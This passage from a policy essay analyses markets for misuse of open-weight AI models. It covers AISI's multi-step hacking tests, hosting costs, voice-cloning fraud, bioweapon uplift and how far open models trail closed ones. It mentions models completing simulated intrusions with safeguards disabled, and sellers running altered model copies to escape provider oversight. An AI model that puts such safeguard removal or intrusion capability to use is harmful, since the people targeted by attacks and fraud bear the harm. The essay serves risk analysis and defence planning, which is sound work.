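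Small gains in a model's reliability matter more when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 32-step task only 19% of the time (0.95³²), assuming that one mistake ends the attempt. Raising its reliability to 99% per step lifts that to 72%, while success at a one-step task rises only from 95% to 99%. A capability that takes many steps can therefore look too unreliable to sell for years, then quickly become useful after a modest improvement in the model.

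AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In July, the best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Until step 11, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a closed model from February, but then it stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. On separate short tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with the February model throughout.

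But models increasingly carry out the whole series themselves. Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no route planted by its designers. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. When an open model can do the same, a service could sell a finished intrusion to a customer who has no idea how it works. The premise about skill, which became true of fake nudes some years ago, is now becoming true of hacking.

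These networks are still easier to break into than many real ones. The Last Ones had no defenders watching for an attack. A buyer would also have to profit from the intrusion without getting caught.

### The cost of running a large model

SDXL fits on a gaming computer, but the most capable open language models don't. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1,500 GB, or more than 60 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

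That keeps most people from running such a model at home, but using one can still be inexpensive because companies with suitable hardware divide the cost among many customers. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models. The DeepSeek V4-Pro attempt was the cheapest but not the best value, because the model was much weaker than GLM-5.2.

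Large models could increase demand for hosted services, because buyers who cannot run a model themselves have to rent access. But they also make sellers more dependent on whoever owns the hardware. A company that runs the model for a seller can see the requests and refuse them. A seller can avoid this oversight by renting whole machines and installing an altered copy of the model, but would need a steady flow of customers to cover the rent. Illicit sellers who run the largest models will therefore have a supplier that authorities can identify, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

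### Slow institutions and severe penalties

The history of nudify services supports the premise that institutions respond slowly. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and Britain's ban on providing nudification tools became law 44 months later. The United States still has no federal law that clearly covers the private sale of a fake nude.

Governments may have been slow because they did not treat the harm as urgent. They would presumably react faster to a service that helped people attack hospitals or make weapons. China proposed export controls in October 2026 on technology for generating malicious software and on some tools that find software flaws. Some lawmakers have begun to hold developers liable as well as users. An Arkansas law of April 2025, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, lets the state sue the developer of an image generator that people used to make deepfakes if the generator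 lacked reasonable safeguards.

Severe punishment should affect how a market operates as much as how large it is. Long prison sentences have not ended the drug trade, where demand is large and customers return. But drug dealers can't advertise on Facebook or appear in an app store, and nudify services get much of their audience through such platforms. A seller who risks decades in prison has to stay hidden, so fewer people see the offer. Buyers and sellers must also worry about dealing with an undercover officer. Markets for the most serious crimes should therefore be smaller, but no study has compared AI services by the severity of the penalties, so the size of the effect is unknown.

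### Defenders with the same models

Moonshot argues that open weights improve security because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a serious point for software flaws. If a program's owner finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker with the same model gains nothing from finding it later. A hospital may also prefer a model it can run privately to one that requires sending its code to another company.

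After someone finds a flaw, somebody still has to write the repair and install it on every affected machine, and an attacker needs just one that the owner missed. The benefit to defenders also depends on the kind of harm. Nobody can protect a photograph from a nudify service by running an image model on it. A bank can guard against a cloned voice by calling the customer back on a known number. AI may help scientists design a vaccine against a new pathogen sooner, but factories and clinics still have to make it and give it to people.

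### A capability that many people want

If an open-weight model could hold a live phone conversation in anyone's voice after hearing a short recording, and a website offered this for $10 a month, fraudsters would use it. So would some jealous former partners, school bullies and pranksters who want to cancel someone else's appointment.

The premises fit this case well. The developer could not recall the model, and someone could remove its consent check. Customers could judge the product from a free sample before buying. The task is short because it needs only one person's voice and one call, and voice models need far less computing power than the largest language models. Most buyers would risk a moderate penalty or think they risked none. A consumer market is likely, and it would probably depend on search engines, app stores and payment companies much as nudify services do.

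*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* points out that a fake nude harms the person in it even when everyone knows it is fake, whereas fraud with a cloned voice works only if it deceives somebody. This gives potential fraud victims an advantage, because families can agree on a code word and employers can require a second check before a transfer. If enough of them do, voice cloning becomes less valuable to fraudsters and some stop paying for it. Better detection would do much less to reduce sales of fake nudes.

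Researchers could track this market with the methods they already use for nudify services. Counting customers would help them estimate harm, since with one victim per use, twice as many customers would mean roughly twice as much harm.

### A capability that few people want

An open-weight model might one day be able to guide someone with little training through making a biological weapon. Models already have some of the abilities this would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the finding does not mean that one could succeed.

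Hardly anyone wants such a weapon, and those who do would make poor customers. They could not test the advice without building the weapon, they would suspect that the seller was a fraud or a police officer, and they would have no reason to buy again. A competent buyer could download the model and use it without a seller. The nudify argument depends on paying customers, who would be scarce here, so a market probably won't form.

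The danger does not depend on a market, though. The invented figures below show how far sales and harm can diverge.

| | Impersonation service | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Users in a year | 100,000 | 10 |
| Sales, if every user paid | $5 million ($50 each) | $50,000 ($5,000 each) |
| Chance that a user succeeds | 20% | 1% |
| People harmed by each success | 1 | 10,000 |
| Average number harmed in a year | 20,000 | 1,000 |

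Sales in the biological case are one hundredth of those in the nudify case, but the average harm is one twentieth, and the injuries would be far worse. If a better model raised the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the average harm would triple to 3,000 with no increase in users or sales.

The average also hides how rarely the harm would occur. If ten users each have a 1% chance of success in a given year, there is about a 90% chance that none of them succeeds. Someone monitoring forums and counting incidents would then record nothing, and might conclude that the model was safe. Evidence about this kind of capability has to come from testing what a model enables an inexperienced person to do, preferably before its release.

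Released weights can't be recalled, and their safeguards can be removed. Both facts matter more in this case than in the impersonation trade, because one user who gets past the safeguards may do as much damage as thousands of the trade's customers. The provider of a closed model might notice a suspicious series of questions, but nobody monitors a downloaded model.

### How far open models trail closed ones

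Capabilities usually appear in closed models first. The delay before an open model matches them gives others time to prepare for the same capabilities to be available without a company's controls. Researchers estimate this delay by taking an open model's score on a test and finding when a closed model first reached that score.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), dated 3 December, used a general index of ability to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports scores from that index. AISI ran its own hacking tests.

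| Estimate, 2026 | Ability | Open model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days; 64 when its weights came out |
| Raschka, December | General, best American open model | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Mozilla, September | Length of tasks | Trend across models | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
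| AISI, July | Simulated attacks with many steps | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, December | Harder simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months, from June to November |

Open models lag closed ones by about three to seven months, with hacking towards the upper end. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the lag has changed little since July. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the cybersecurity scores rest on only a few tests. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the lag may be slightly shorter than its figures suggest.

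When its weights came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind on the general index but about five months behind on the simulated attacks. Moonshot's filtering may have caused some of that difference. But open models generally seem to trail further in hacking than in other work, so filtering cannot be the whole explanation unless other developers did it too.

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other fields. The figures also count from the day a closed model became public, but a laboratory may have had the ability earlier in an unreleased model.

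Trend lines are a poor guide to when open models will catch up with closed ones. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) extended one in June and got a date of 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that day. Dborin doubted the date because the average delay across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. According to Mozilla's figures, the length of tasks that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, and closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, or around August 2027.

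### What a few months are good for

Suppose a closed model can find a new class of software flaw, and an open model can do the same five months later. If the closed model's developer gives a software company access immediately, and the company needs three months to find and fix its flaws, customers have two months to install the fixes before the open model can find those flaws. If the company gets access two months late, customers have no time left. A developer can lengthen the warning period by letting defenders use a model before its public release.

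A consumer market appears later than the capability behind it, because somebody has to build a service and find customers. A measurable nudify trade existed about a year after Stable Diffusion's release. Banks and schools might therefore have a year or more to prepare for impersonation, counting from the first closed model capable of it to the first popular service. There is no such delay for a biological weapon, since a lone user can start on the day the weights come out.

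Many of the necessary preparations take years. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to stay widely available. They favour a broad set of defences that goes well beyond keeping these models out of the wrong hands, and argue that resilience, the most neglected of them, "must become central". That could mean bank procedures that don't rely on a caller's voice to prove identity, or better outbreak detection and faster vaccine production to protect against biological threats.

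Current policy gives their expectation some support. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would also have had little effect on the best open models, since the leading one is Chinese and about three months ahead of its American rival on Raschka's index.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. The nudify trade makes this less reassuring, because slow organisational change held back the defence more than the abuse. The sellers were small, had no procedures to reform and moved within about a year, while schools, police forces and legislatures took several years.

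Resilience also helps less with irreversible harm. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but it's hard to compensate someone for a fake nude that classmates have already seen, and impossible to compensate the dead. So the case for restricting or delaying a release is strongest where a single use could kill many people, and weakest where the harm is small and reversible and defenders can use the model too. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Kamachee and colleagues add that early releases shape what users expect and what other developers do, so one company's safeguards can matter even when a rival has none.

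### Predictions that could be checked

The predictions below follow from the narrower argument that a market needs many buyers, a short task and a result that buyers can judge. Their dates and thresholds are rough estimates.

1. **An open-weight model will solve Zero Energy by the end of June 2027.** GPT-6 Astra, which solved it, was available by October 2026, and a delay of four to seven months from then leads to a date between February and May. A failure by the end of 2027 would suggest that open models are falling further behind on long tasks.

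2. **On AISI's hacking tests, the delay will stay between two and nine months through 2027.** If Mozilla's growth rates hold and apply to hacking as well, this prediction will fail in the summer.

3. **Open-weight models will still produce most synthetic NCII videos on forums in early 2028.** Researchers could check this by repeating the 4chan study, in which Wan alone accounted for two-thirds. A majority for closed models would mean that open weights matter less to this material than its history suggests.

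4. **By the end of 2027, more than half of the criminal chatbots that researchers can trace to a model will run on open weights.** The figure was one in seven in 2023. Open models have become cheap and are only months behind, and a provider cannot close the account of someone who runs one privately. If closed models keep their majority, criminals must value the best performance more than secure access.

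5. **At least 20 websites or bots will sell live impersonation to ordinary consumers by the end of 2027, with more than a million visits a month between them.** They will offer free samples and charge less than $20 for a first purchase. If the sellers are still mostly on criminal forums by then, easy use and a product that buyers can check are not enough to create a mass market.

6. **No comparable market for help with biological weapons will appear by the end of 2028.** A systematic search of forums and messaging apps should find, at most, a few sellers with no sign of returning customers. Finding a real market would refute this account of demand. Finding none would say almost nothing about whether one person, somewhere, was already using a downloaded model.
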